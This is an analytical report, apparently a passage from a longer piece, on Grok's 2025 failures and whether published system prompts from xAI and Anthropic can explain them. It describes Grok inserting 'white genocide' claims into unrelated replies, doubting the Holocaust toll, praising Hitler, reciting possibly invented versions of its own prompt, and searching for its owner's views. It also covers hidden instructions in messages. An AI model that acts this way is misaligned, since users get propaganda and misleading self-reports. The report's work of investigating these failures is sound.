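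The public therefore can't test this explanation. To rerun the failure, an outsider would need the instruction's exact wording, its position in the prompt, the model snapshot in use on 14 May, and the posts the bot received with each question. A rerun would show how often the instruction led Grok off topic. It might also explain why so many replies that afternoon were normal. A model can follow an instruction in some replies and ignore it in others, or the edit may have reached only part of the service. xAI's statement mentions only the reply bot on X, so someone who checked a screenshot that day in the separate Grok app might have seen nothing wrong.

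### The prompt that Grok recited

One candidate for the missing text comes from Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, who questioned Grok about its instructions and received what Grok described as a verbatim copy. The Independent's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot blames 'programming error' for Holocaust denial* (2025) quotes it. The text instructs Grok to accept "white genocide" in South Africa as real, to remain sceptical of mainstream narratives that dismiss it, and to "ensure this perspective is reflected in your responses, even if the query is unrelated".

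Tufekci suggested that someone meant to write an instruction for questions about racial violence but botched the opening words, "When responding to queries", so that it applied to every query. If the text is genuine, this seems unlikely, because the phrase about unrelated queries is an instruction to produce exactly the behavior users saw.

A model can copy out its system prompt, and in February Grok did so correctly. But it generates the copy like any other reply, so an invented prompt can look just as convincing as a real one. There were particular reasons for doubt in May:

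- Grok's replies to CNBC about its instructions cited X users' posts and news stories about its own behaviour. Futurism describes another conversation in which it did the same. Many of those posts already suspected a planted instruction, so Grok could have composed a text to fit them.
- Grok added that the instruction had entered its system on Wednesday. A system prompt does not normally record when someone added each line, and Grok could not have remembered the change, so this detail probably came from somewhere else.
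- Grok contradicted itself. It told some users that it had instructions to accept the claim and told another that it had none. Someone later deleted replies of both kinds, according to the CNN report.

Unsolicited remarks are somewhat better evidence. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) quotes a reply about whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation. Partway through, Grok wrote that it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real" and to treat the song "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated. The user had not asked about South Africa or the prompt, so this reply is less likely to echo a suspicion in the question. It also agrees with Tufekci's text, which mentions the same song. This agreement supports the gist of that text, but not its exact wording.

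Anyone could add Tufekci's text to a prompt for a Grok model and count the off-topic replies. A high rate would show that such an instruction is enough to cause the failure, but not that xAI's bot had received it.

### The Holocaust answer of 15 May

On 15 May, an X user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok gave the accepted figure of around six million, attributed it to "mainstream sources", and added that it was sceptical "without primary evidence, as numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". When another user asked about this the next day, Grok replied that an unauthorised change on 14 May had made it question mainstream narratives and that the problem was "corrected by May 15", according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025).

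Friday's reply is almost no evidence of the cause. Grok had no memory of how it had produced Thursday's answer, and by then it could find xAI's statement about an unauthorised change on X. Yet some coverage presented the chatbot's explanation as the company's. Kassam (2025) correctly attributes it to Grok in the article, but the headline, *Musk's AI firm blames error for its Holocaust scepticism*, attributes it to the firm. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* also says that the company blamed the earlier edit. But The Decoder wrote on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected, and The Express Tribune (2025) also reported that xAI had yet to clarify the matter. The claim that xAI confirmed the link may therefore rest on Grok's own posts.

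The timing is some evidence against a link between the edit and the Holocaust answer. By Thursday morning, the off-topic replies had stopped, and Grok's replies to CNBC stated that nobody had programmed it to promote "white genocide". If xAI had already removed the edit, the edit could not have directly caused an answer that Grok gave later that day. But the reports date the Holocaust answer only to Thursday, and they don't give a time for the removal, so we can't establish which came first.

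The wording supports a link. The instructions in Tufekci's text were to stress the need for "more primary data" and to doubt "mainstream narratives", and the Holocaust answer closely resembles them. The Decoder considers it possible that Grok applied a general instruction about scepticism to a subject the instruction's author never had in mind. This argument depends on the accuracy of Tufekci's text, which Grok may have partly invented in its usual style.

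Grok's ordinary prompt could also be the cause. The version xAI published for the reply bot includes the sentence "You are extremely skeptical", according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. If that sentence was already there on Thursday, Grok might occasionally have expressed doubt about well-established figures because of it, without any unauthorised edit.

Later checks do not rule out that Grok sometimes expresses doubts about the Holocaust death toll under its ordinary prompt. The Independent reported that on Sunday 18 May Grok gave the six million figure and cited extensive historical evidence, and The Decoder got a similar result by 21 May. If Grok expresses such doubts in one out of 20 conversations, five checks would still miss them about 77% of the time. One widely reported bad answer and a handful of good ones are too few to show whether the edit raised the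 failure rate.

### The softer answers of April

In the April case, by contrast, Grok's answers stayed different after xAI had withdrawn the edit that seemed to explain the change. On 13 April 2025, The Decoder reported that Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer named Musk or Trump when asked who was the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. Both said the largest source was hard to identify, even when the reporter rephrased the question or asked follow-up questions.

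Grok's answers had also become cautious on other subjects. It described the threat from climate change as dependent on "perspective and priorities", and said that Trump "pushes boundaries" but that "destroy" was too strong a word for his effect on democratic institutions. But Grok 3 did criticise Trump's rhetoric on Ukraine, which it said risked legitimising disinformation.

According to The Decoder's May article, xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The article concludes that xAI may have used other means, such as fine-tuning the model or adjusting its output probabilities. When someone called for openness about such controls, Babuschkin answered "Good point", which does not show that xAI was using them.

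The Decoder's suspicion is reasonable, but the tests can't confirm it. xAI didn't publish its prompts until May, so outsiders had to take its word that the prompt was the same. The February edit had gone live without approval, which makes that assurance less convincing even if xAI gave it honestly. Search results may also have changed, since by April the web contained many articles about Grok's earlier answers. Chance is less likely, because both models kept giving the new answer through several rewordings. Still, The Decoder had noted in February that Grok's answers varied and sometimes defended Musk and Trump.

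If Grok 2 had also named Musk or Trump before, both models' answers had shifted in the same direction. xAI could have retrained both, but a change to a shared prompt, search tool or output filter would be a simpler explanation. The hedging that TheWrap saw on 24 February also suggests that part of the shift happened overnight, which would be fast for fine-tuning. Testing the weights themselves would have required answers saved from both models in February, with search off and a known prompt.

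## The Grok failures of July 2025 and the published prompt

After the May incident, xAI began posting Grok's system prompts on GitHub with a dated public history of changes, which this report calls a versioned prompt. When Grok started praising Adolf Hitler on X on 8 July 2025, outsiders checked that history, and many blamed a suspicious new line they found there. Four days later xAI blamed other instructions, including wording that had never appeared in the public history.

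### From the announcement to the shutdown

Musk announced on Friday 4 July that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. xAI added several lines to the published prompt at 4:01 p.m. Pacific time that Sunday. According to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* (2025), one line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another told it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it had good evidence for them. The Verge warned that xAI might also have made unpublished changes.

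The first complaints were about partisan answers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported on Tuesday morning, in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Users were already blaming the new instructions.

By then xAI had made another change, which it disclosed only later and dates to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July. On Tuesday Grok's replies became far more extreme. After a troll account named Cindy Steinberg called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists", Grok responded with an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the 1992 video game Wolfenstein 3D. xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13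 p.m., some 16 hours after the change.

xAI also deleted the "politically incorrect" line. Ars Technica's *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* puts the deletion late on Tuesday, while Neumann and colleagues date the commit (a recorded change to the files) to 9 July. Both can be right, because 5 p.m. on Tuesday in California is already Wednesday in universal time. In that case xAI deleted the line after it had switched off the bot, and the deletion cannot be what stopped the posts.

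### The cause that observers found

The new line was an obvious possible cause of the posts. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council raised this possibility in a comment quoted by Ars Technica. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes 'MechaHitler,' Twitter Becomes X* named both the new line and the one about biased media, and welcomed that the public could at least follow changes to the prompt. On 10 July, Willison gave the same two lines as his "best guess" at the cause. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond.

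This was a sensible use of the evidence they had, but anyone who looks for a cause only in a list of published changes will miss an unpublished one.

xAI gave its explanation in a long statement on Grok's X account in the night of 11 to 12 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it, and the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces the technical part. xAI wrote that an update to code "upstream" of the bot had appended a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that the company no longer intended to use. They told Grok, among other things, to mention any related news or backstory, to be "maximally based" (slang for unapologetically opinionated) and to leave out links and citations. xAI held three of the instructions responsible:

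- Grok was to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It was to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

xAI said these lines led Grok to put engagement above its other values and to reinforce any leanings already in a thread, including hate speech.

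The same day, Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the sentence about offending people who are politically correct appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. He concluded that xAI was updating the repository by hand, and urged it to publish new prompts automatically when it deployed them. Gruber (2025) noted that publishing prompt changes had been xAI's main "trust us" argument since May, but that the company had not published all of them.

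The mismatch was only partial. TechYes reported that the prompt xAI published in May already contained "You are extremely skeptical", a sentence that also appears in the appended instructions. Those instructions may have been an older version of the reply bot's prompt that remained in the code.

The public history was therefore incomplete, and it had led observers to a different text from the one xAI blamed. Automatic publication might not have prevented this, because if other software adds instructions after loading the prompt file, even an exact copy of the file will lack them. Only a record of the complete text sent to the model would have shown the old lines.

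Some later accounts give an explanation that is wrong, or at least differs from xAI's. In its article on the New York Times test of Grok's prompts, The Decoder wrote that Grok praised Hitler after being told to be "politically incorrect", but did not mention the deprecated instructions. Neumann and colleagues print several of the July commits but write that xAI blamed "unauthorized changes", which was its explanation in May.

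### The case for the published line

The timing and content of the published line make it a plausible cause. It was new, it encouraged Grok to say offensive things, and the worst posts followed within two days. The New York Times test also suggests that the 6 July prompt affected Grok's answers. Reporters asked Grok whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 16 May prompt, it declined to answer without neutral statistics, but under the July prompt it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. xAI also deleted the line during the crisis, which suggests that its staff suspected it too.

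xAI had published the line about 31 hours before the Monday night update, and the complaints from that period are mostly about partisan answers. Grok's praise for Hitler came after the update. The published lines could explain the partisan answers without explaining the praise for Hitler.

One set of replies doesn't fit this division. Before xAI published the new lines on Sunday, Grok told users that Jewish executives dominate Hollywood studios and that critics link this to progressive themes in films. If staff updated the repository by hand, the line may have been in the running prompt before it was public, so these replies don't rule it out as a cause. They do show that publication time is a poor guide to when a line took effect.

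Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, doubted that the line was strong enough to cause the failures. In *No Grok No* (2025), Mowshowitz was very confident that adding it to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing like them. The same post quotes Wyatt Walls, who had found the February instruction about Musk and Trump. Walls pointed to another possible cause in the published prompt history, a much larger edit two days earlier that had removed warnings to be careful with X posts and web search results.

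Perhaps the best evidence that the old line didn't make Grok praise Hitler is that xAI added a very similar permission on 12 July, which begins "Your response can be politically incorrect". If xAI had thought the old line was the cause, it would have been reckless to bring it back within four days. But xAI might have been reckless, or wrong about the cause.

### The case for the unpublished instructions

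The deprecated instructions fit the timing better because the most extreme posts came in the 16 hours between the update and the shutdown. Many of the worst replies also came in threads where users were already hostile or asked leading questions, as we would expect from a bot instructed to reflect the tone of a post.

Mowshowitz also noted that, by all reports, only the public Grok account had gone wrong, not the private Grok tab. This agrees with xAI's statement that the fault affected no other service. Musk had already given xAI's explanation by 10 July, when he blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate Grok, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*. In software, a regression is a fault that appears or returns after an update.

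Everything known about these instructions comes from xAI, which is the main weakness of its explanation. The company had reasons to prefer this explanation. An accident in old code is less embarrassing than a policy that its owner had promoted for weeks, and it meant the underlying model was not at fault just after the launch of Grok 4 on 9 July. xAI says it found the three lines through "multiple ablations", tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the failure stops. It published no failure rates or transcripts from these tests and did not say whether the published "politically incorrect" line was present during them.

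xAI's statement also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", which an ablation could not show. If removing a line from the prompt stops the failure, then the line was necessary for the failure in that model, but it might not have had the same effect on another model.

An update made on Monday night can't have caused the Hollywood replies, which Grok posted the weekend before. Those replies were milder and were partly a response to a leading question, so they may have had a separate cause, but xAI's statement does not address them.

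### The case for the model itself

Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes in an update to the 10 July post, thought it "very credulous" to blame a prompt edit, because a small change to the prompt can't push other models into racism or Nazism. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who once worked at Twitter, had similar doubts. He said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a company should prevent hateful replies mainly in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. He thought a change in training was a more likely explanation for the posts than the deleted line. Mowshowitz also treated fine-tuning as the default explanation, partly because Musk's posts suggested that xAI was doing some fine-tuning at the time.

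Musk's own comments partly support this view. In a 12 July post that Maginative reproduces, he wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the large model that a company trains first and then adapts into a product.

These arguments combine two claims that need different evidence. One is that xAI had altered the weights shortly before the failure. Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, denied this in an August letter to members of Congress, writing that "no alterations to model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning" were involved, according to Jewish Insider. The private tab behaved normally, which also counts against a new model if the tab and the bot used the same snapshot. Retraining would not easily explain such a sudden start either, unless xAI switched to the new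 weights on Monday night.

The other claim is that Grok's weights had long been easy to push in this direction, and that the July instructions exposed the weakness. Lim's denial doesn't contradict this, because a model can have a weakness without any recent change. Willison also argues in his post that even if a prompt edit unlocked the behaviour, it could only do so because xAI took a looser approach to safety than other companies.

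Bicking's and Messing's remarks are hard to use against xAI's final explanation. Messing was commenting on the deleted line, before xAI had given that explanation, and Bicking's remark also seems to predate it. Neither had considered a prompt that told the bot to reflect the tone of hostile threads, which might affect other models more. Musk's remark is ambiguous too, because he was describing the problem of avoiding both "woke" and "mechahitler" answers, not the origin of the 8 July posts.

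The most likely explanation is that the unpublished instructions triggered the failure in a model that was unusually easy to influence. The published line may have contributed, since xAI says the old instructions were appended, which suggests that the rest of the prompt was still there. But no one can tell how much the unpublished instructions, the published line and the model each contributed without failure rates for different combinations of prompt and model, like the invented ones in the earlier table.

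### The experiment that would separate them

A tester would need the threads from 8 July, the Grok 3 snapshot that the bot was using, and four versions of its prompt. The published line and the deprecated instructions would each be present in two of the four. Everything else would stay the same, including the search results. The explanations predict different results:

| Prompt | If the published line was enough | If the unpublished instructions were enough | If the model needed neither |
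|---|---|---|---|
| Neither text | Rare | Rare | Common |
| Published line only | Common | Rare | Common |
| Unpublished instructions only | Rare | Common | Common |
| Both texts | Common | Common | Common |

If the failure was common only in the last row, it needed both texts. The tester could then repeat all four tests with an earlier Grok snapshot, to see whether xAI had changed the weights, and with other companies' models. If the other companies' models stayed polite when given both texts and Grok did not, Bicking would be right that the prompt alone is a poor explanation, but xAI could still be right about which lines mattered.

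xAI seems to have run part of this experiment. Besides the ablations, it says it simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies, to confirm that deleting the instructions had solved the problem. Without the numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the failures fell from 50% to zero or from 2% to 1%.

No outsider appears to have run this test. The New York Times came closest, but it took its questions from an opinion survey and used the prompts that xAI had published. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times's finding that by 11 July about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, despite the general shift to the right. This shows how hard the effects of such prompts are to predict. The Times also tried a version of Grok for businesses that runs without these instructions, and The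 Decoder reports that its answers were much more neutral. But the test provides little evidence about a bot that praised Hitler in hostile threads under instructions that were not in the repository.

An outsider who wanted to try now could not be sure of the old instructions' exact wording. *Groks instructies* gives the text, but one key line reads "You tell like it is" in the full list and "You tell it like it is" where xAI identifies the instructions at fault. Many of the posts are also gone. Mowshowitz warned that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot of a thread may not show everything the bot received.

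The model is also harder to get. xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* lists Grok 3 among the models it removed from its API. Requests for "grok-3" still work, but xAI sends them to Grok 4.3, so a careless tester could test the newer model and wrongly conclude that Grok 3 wasn't at fault. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported in February that Musk had promised to release Grok 3 openly, which would let people rerun the test. xAI doesn't appear to have done so, and a released version might differ from the snapshot the bot used on 8 July.

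### The Grok 4 edits of mid-July

Willison and others soon found that, when asked for an opinion on a controversial subject, Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict, it searched for posts "from:elonmusk" that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas.

Nothing in the published prompt told Grok 4 to search for Musk's views. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that the prompt asked for sources representing all sides. Willison suspected that the model could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and used Musk's views to guide its answers. The wording of the question mattered a lot. When asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok 4 gave a longer answer with a range of sources.

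xAI later gave much the same explanation. In the statement that Willison quotes on 15 July, it said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then looked for what xAI or Musk might have said. It described a second problem too. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 had none to give, searched the web, and found the viral meme about "MechaHitler". The earlier failure had thus become a search result. A screenshot in which Grok 4 gave that surname would have looked like the July failure again, although the model, the prompt and the cause were all different.

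This time xAI published the lines it changed, so the wording before and after each edit is public. Neumann and colleagues give the commit numbers for most of the July changes, and Willison quotes the line about identity.

| Date of the commit (July 2025) | Commit | Change | Extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not given | Added | "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" |
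| 9 (late on 8 July in the US) | c5de4a1 | Deleted | The same line |
| 12 | 82a9ce7 | Added | "Your response can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated" |
| 15 | e6157db8 | Deleted | "You never parrot the crap from context" |
| 15 | e6157db8 | Added | "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" |
| By 15 | A separate commit | Added | "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" |

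The last two lines address the two Grok 4 problems. While xAI still offered the original Grok 4 through its API, a tester could have asked for its surname 100 times with the line about outside sources and 100 times without it, using the same saved search results. A large difference would have shown that the line worked. Its absence would still have been only part of the cause, because the problem also depended on the model's habit of searching for its own identity and on the meme being on the web.

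Comparing the public chatbot's behavior before and after 15 July is a weaker test. The prompt on 13 July included a developer's note that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". If the searches for Musk's views stopped a few weeks later, either the new line or a new set of weights could be the cause.

Even when a prompt is published, the date of an edit is not enough to identify it. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported that the mid-July edit removed the permission to be politically incorrect, but according to The Decoder's account of the Times analysis, xAI restored it on 15 July. The repository holds separate files for different parts of Grok, so both reports may be right about different prompts. To repeat the comparison, a tester has to record the file and commit as well as the date.

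## Prompts that companies publish, and what they leave out

In July 2025, observers who relied on xAI's public prompt history blamed Grok's failure on a different instruction from the one the company later named. That history was poor evidence of the instructions Grok had received. A published prompt is most useful for explaining a failure if it is complete, dated, tied to what the company deployed, and specific to one product and one model.

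### What goes wrong without each property

A published prompt is complete if it contains every part of the running prompt. If a part is missing, a tester can run the published text hundreds of times without including the instruction that caused the failure.

Comparing incomplete versions of a prompt can also mislead. Claude has a tool for ending abusive conversations, and the published prompt for Claude Fable 5 told the model to give one warning before using it. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 doesn't mention the tool. Willison had an OpenAI model summarise the differences, and its summary presented the old procedure as replaced. But Willison found that Fable 5.1 still followed the old procedure, so Anthropic had probably moved it into an unpublished block.

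A reader can match a screenshot to a version of the prompt if each edit is dated precisely enough. Grok's "white genocide" replies of May 2025 started and stopped within a day. If a history gave only the day of each edit, a reader could not tell which wording was in use when Grok posted a particular reply that day.

A published prompt is tied to deployment if there is evidence that the service used it. There was no such evidence for xAI's repository in July 2025, when staff updated it by hand and other software added instructions that it didn't show. A chatbot's behaviour can sometimes supply the evidence. In one example in the published prompt for Fable 5.1, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the model declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison sent Claude the same request and got almost the same reply, including the axolotl.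 That would be very unlikely unless the passage was in the running prompt or Anthropic had used it in training. The match doesn't confirm the rest of the published prompt.

A published prompt for one product can also mislead someone investigating another. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new published prompt for the Claude app, which includes an instruction to keep answers focused and concise. The same day, it added the word limit to Claude Code that later turned out to lower performance. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's prompt. A programmer who searched the public archive for the cause of the decline would have found a very similar instruction that had nothing to do with it.

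### Anthropic's archive

Anthropic began publishing its system prompts in August 2024. Alex Albert, its head of developer relations, announced on X that release notes would show the current prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*. xAI opened its repository nine months later, in May 2025, though people sometimes credit it with being the first company to publish its system prompts.

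The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade AI companies on safety, counts 25 prompt versions for 13 models in Anthropic's archive as of 3 June 2026. Six of those models had more than one version, so their prompts changed while the model name shown to users stayed the same.

Anthropic has published three versions of the prompt for Claude Opus 5, a later model, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026. Suppose a parent reported in September that Opus 5, with web search off, had given a dose of a children's painkiller from memory. A reader who asks the same question in November may be referred to the label or a pharmacist instead. Both could be telling the truth, because the July prompt has no section on medicines, while the October version instructs the model not to give a number for a child from memory when it can't search.

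In the 30 October version of Opus 5's system prompt, Anthropic told the model not to answer a voting question by pointing users to the candidate associated with their party or ideology. On 9 November, Anthropic added that the model can name a candidate who fits the views a user has described. A screenshot of Opus 5 naming a candidate is therefore hard to judge without its date.

The archive is far from complete, and Anthropic now acknowledges this. In late November 2026, Anthropic's introduction to the archive had a notice that, for current models, it contains one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic doesn't publish. An October copy of the page didn't have this notice. Because the notice refers only to "some chats", even a tester who turns search off can't be sure of getting the published version.

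The notice also weakens any argument that assumes a prompt wasn't edited. In Vasilyev's 30-day test, Opus 5's scores became more neutral for five days although the published prompt hadn't changed. An edit to one of the unpublished versions could still have caused this.

Tool descriptions are also missing. In April 2026, Willison asked Claude to list its tools and got 23 names, including web search and a recipe display. He thinks the descriptions are arguably even more important than the published text, at least for people who want to make full use of the app.

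Rerunning a published prompt without the tools it mentions can cause errors. Under the published prompt for Opus 4.7, Claude must call a tool named tool_search before it concludes that it lacks access to something, such as the user's calendar. If a tester pastes this prompt into an API request without adding the tool, the model can't follow that instruction and might make an error that no user of the app would see.

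### What changed between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7

Even with these gaps, a dated history is useful because it gives people who suspect a change specific edits to test. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compares the prompt of 5 February 2026 with that of 16 April. Willison had Claude Code split Anthropic's archive into separate files and load them into Git, a program that tracks changes to text, with each version under its publication date. Git could then list every line Anthropic had added or removed.

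| Change in April 2026 | Possible effect on answers |
|---|---|
| Added: Claude can decline to give a one-word answer on a contested issue | A bare "yes" about a politician becomes a paragraph |
| Added: no precise diet or exercise figures for users who show signs of disordered eating | A calorie target disappears |
| Added: extreme caution for the rest of a conversation after a refusal over child safety | Claude refuses a harmless follow-up question |
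| Added: a reasonable attempt before questions about minor details | Claude asks fewer questions first |
| Removed: avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" | The words may become more common |
| Removed: a statement that Donald Trump is the current president | Claude relies on what it learned in training |

The effects in the right-hand column are guesses based on the wording, and a tester would have to check each one. The one about one-word answers is directly relevant to failure reports because, as Willison notes, people often force a chatbot to say yes or no to a controversial question and then post a screenshot. If someone posted such a screenshot in March and a reader who asked the same question in May got a careful paragraph, the new instruction is an obvious possible cause.

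Anthropic changed the model and the prompt on the same day, so either could have caused the difference in answers. A tester could separate the two effects by running Opus 4.7 through the API with and without the new instruction. If the model avoids one-word answers either way, the new weights are probably enough to explain the difference.

The line about Trump, like the suspension notice in the Opus 5 prompt, filled a gap in one model's knowledge. According to Willison, Opus 4.6 would deny that Trump was president if the line were missing, because its knowledge ended too early and it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Opus 4.7 has reliable knowledge up to January 2026, so Anthropic could drop the line.

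Willison presumed that Anthropic had removed the line about "genuinely" and "honestly" because Opus 4.7 no longer overused such words. Later entries cast some doubt on this. Anthropic included the same instruction in the first prompt for Opus 5 in July and added it when it moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Either the habit returned in newer models or Opus 4.7 had never lost it. Comparing only two versions of a prompt can easily mislead readers about the model.

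Anthropic's archive contains the prompts but no reasons for the edits, so readers have to guess at them. Willison noticed that a long passage banning the reproduction of song lyrics appeared in the Fable 5.1 prompt within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. The lawsuit is a plausible reason for the ban, but the archive doesn't confirm it. The Future of Life Institute's definition of full transparency includes an explanation of how and why a company made its main design decisions.

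Willison has since built a public copy of the archive that checks for new versions daily. This provides some protection against a company quietly changing its record of past prompts, at least for changes made after September 2026. Older entries carry the dates Anthropic gave them.

### xAI's repository

xAI's repository covers more kinds of product than Anthropic's archive. The Future of Life Institute lists prompts for Grok 4 on its website and on X, for Grok 3, for a feature that explains posts on X, and for the reply bot. The repository also includes text that xAI inserts before developers' own prompts in its API. An earlier edition of the index from the Future of Life Institute listed the same five groups.

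Neither list includes Grok's personas, which are characters with their own prompts, including a romantic anime girl, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. Outsiders know about these prompts because Grok's website exposed them, as 404 Media reported in *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. One persona's prompt told Grok to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. A user who got such an answer from that persona could post a genuine screenshot, and a reader who checked the prompt for ordinary Grok would find nothing to explain it.

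The repository's lack of updates is now a bigger problem than its gaps in coverage. The Future of Life Institute recorded the last update as December 2025, while a September 2026 copy of the company's GitHub page, now named SpaceXAI, listed it as 18 November 2025. Either way, the repository had gone about nine months or more without a public update. xAI had replaced the model in that time, since Grok 4.3 was in use by July 2026.

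xAI may have left the prompt alone, but it seems more likely to have stopped publishing the changes. The repository would look the same either way. xAI was still using GitHub on 10 September 2026, when it updated the code for Grok Build, its programming tool, and for the algorithm behind X's main feed.

The index overstates xAI's openness about its prompts. It describes xAI as regularly releasing the full text of the prompts used across its Grok products, but the last update was about six months old when the Institute stopped collecting evidence, and xAI's account of July 2025 shows that the full text had not been public. The entry records what xAI has posted, which is easier to check than whether that text matches what Grok receives.

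| Property | Anthropic's archive | xAI's repository |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | One version of the core prompt, without tool descriptions | Lacked the instructions that xAI blamed in July 2025 |
| Dated | To the day | To the minute, but for publication rather than use |
| Tied to deployment | Anthropic's word, and sometimes matching behaviour | xAI's word, with updates made by hand in 2025 |
| Specific | One page per model, for the chat apps only | Separate files for several products, but no personas on the Institute's lists |
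| Most recent change | Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026 | November or December 2025 |

Anthropic's archive is better evidence than xAI's published prompts for a failure in the autumn of 2026, because its entries are recent and a tester can at least run one version that some users received. With xAI, a tester would have to guess whether a prompt from 2025 still applied.

### The other companies

The Future of Life Institute found no transparency on system prompts for the deployed models of the other seven companies it covers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. None of them appears to have started publishing the prompt of its main chat app since June. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes such prompts, which overlooks xAI's repository but is fair if it counts only labs that were still keeping their public record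 up to date.

Programming tools are an exception. Willison links to the public code of OpenAI's Codex and Mistral's Vibe, which includes their prompts. Codex's code also contains two prompts that the program adds automatically at the end of a turn when a user has set it a goal. Public code is better evidence than a separate web page because people can see both the text and how the program assembles it. But it doesn't show the prompts that ChatGPT and Mistral's chatbot use.

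OpenAI also publishes its Model Spec, a document of about 28,000 words on how its models should behave, with six dated versions between May 2024 and December 2025. Readers can use it to judge whether an answer fails OpenAI's own standards, but not to rerun the failure, because it describes intended behaviour and is not the text that ChatGPT receives. The Institute grades the publication of system prompts and of behaviour specifications under separate indicators, which are only two of the ten in its information-sharing category. OpenAI received a B− in that category without publishing ChatGPT's prompt, while xAI received a D.

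### What official rules require

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 7.1, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, signatories must describe in a Model Report how they intend a model to operate, including its principles, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and its system prompt.

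The report goes to the EU's AI Office. The Code asks companies to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce serious risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the Code. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this measure, and Meta declined to sign. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have therefore agreed to show a regulator a text that they don't show their users.

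A regulator with the prompt could check some explanations that outsiders have to take on trust. But Measure 7.1 would have done little to explain the Grok failure of July 2025. It covers how a company intends its model to operate, and xAI said the harmful instructions were old ones it no longer intended to use. The measure also refers to "the system prompt" in the singular, while a service like Claude uses several versions at once.

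The Code's rules on serious incidents might help more. Signatories have to send the authorities a timeline and a root cause analysis, and keep the records for at least five years. But most failure reports concern a wrong or offensive answer, and probably fall well below the threshold for a serious incident.

Neumann and colleagues mention that some governments require AI vendors to disclose system prompts for compliance. A company could satisfy such a rule by showing the prompt to an official, so the rule would not necessarily help a member of the public check a screenshot.

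### Reasons for secrecy

Most developers keep their prompts confidential, and some instruct the model to refuse requests for them. Neumann and colleagues accept that secrecy can serve legitimate purposes. It protects a company's methods from competitors and makes it harder for users to find and evade safety rules or to attack the system with instructions hidden in other text.

Companies understandably worry that rivals will copy their prompts, since Willison has shown how OpenAI built an entire study mode for ChatGPT from custom instructions. But Anthropic has kept publishing its prompts for more than two years in a very competitive market, and xAI released its prompts under a licence that lets others reuse them. Competitors can often get a prompt anyway by persuading the chatbot to repeat it. Secrecy may therefore hinder an outside tester, who needs to know that a text is genuine, more than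 a rival who only wants ideas. The case for secrecy is stronger for tool descriptions, which reveal more about how a product works, and Anthropic leaves these out.

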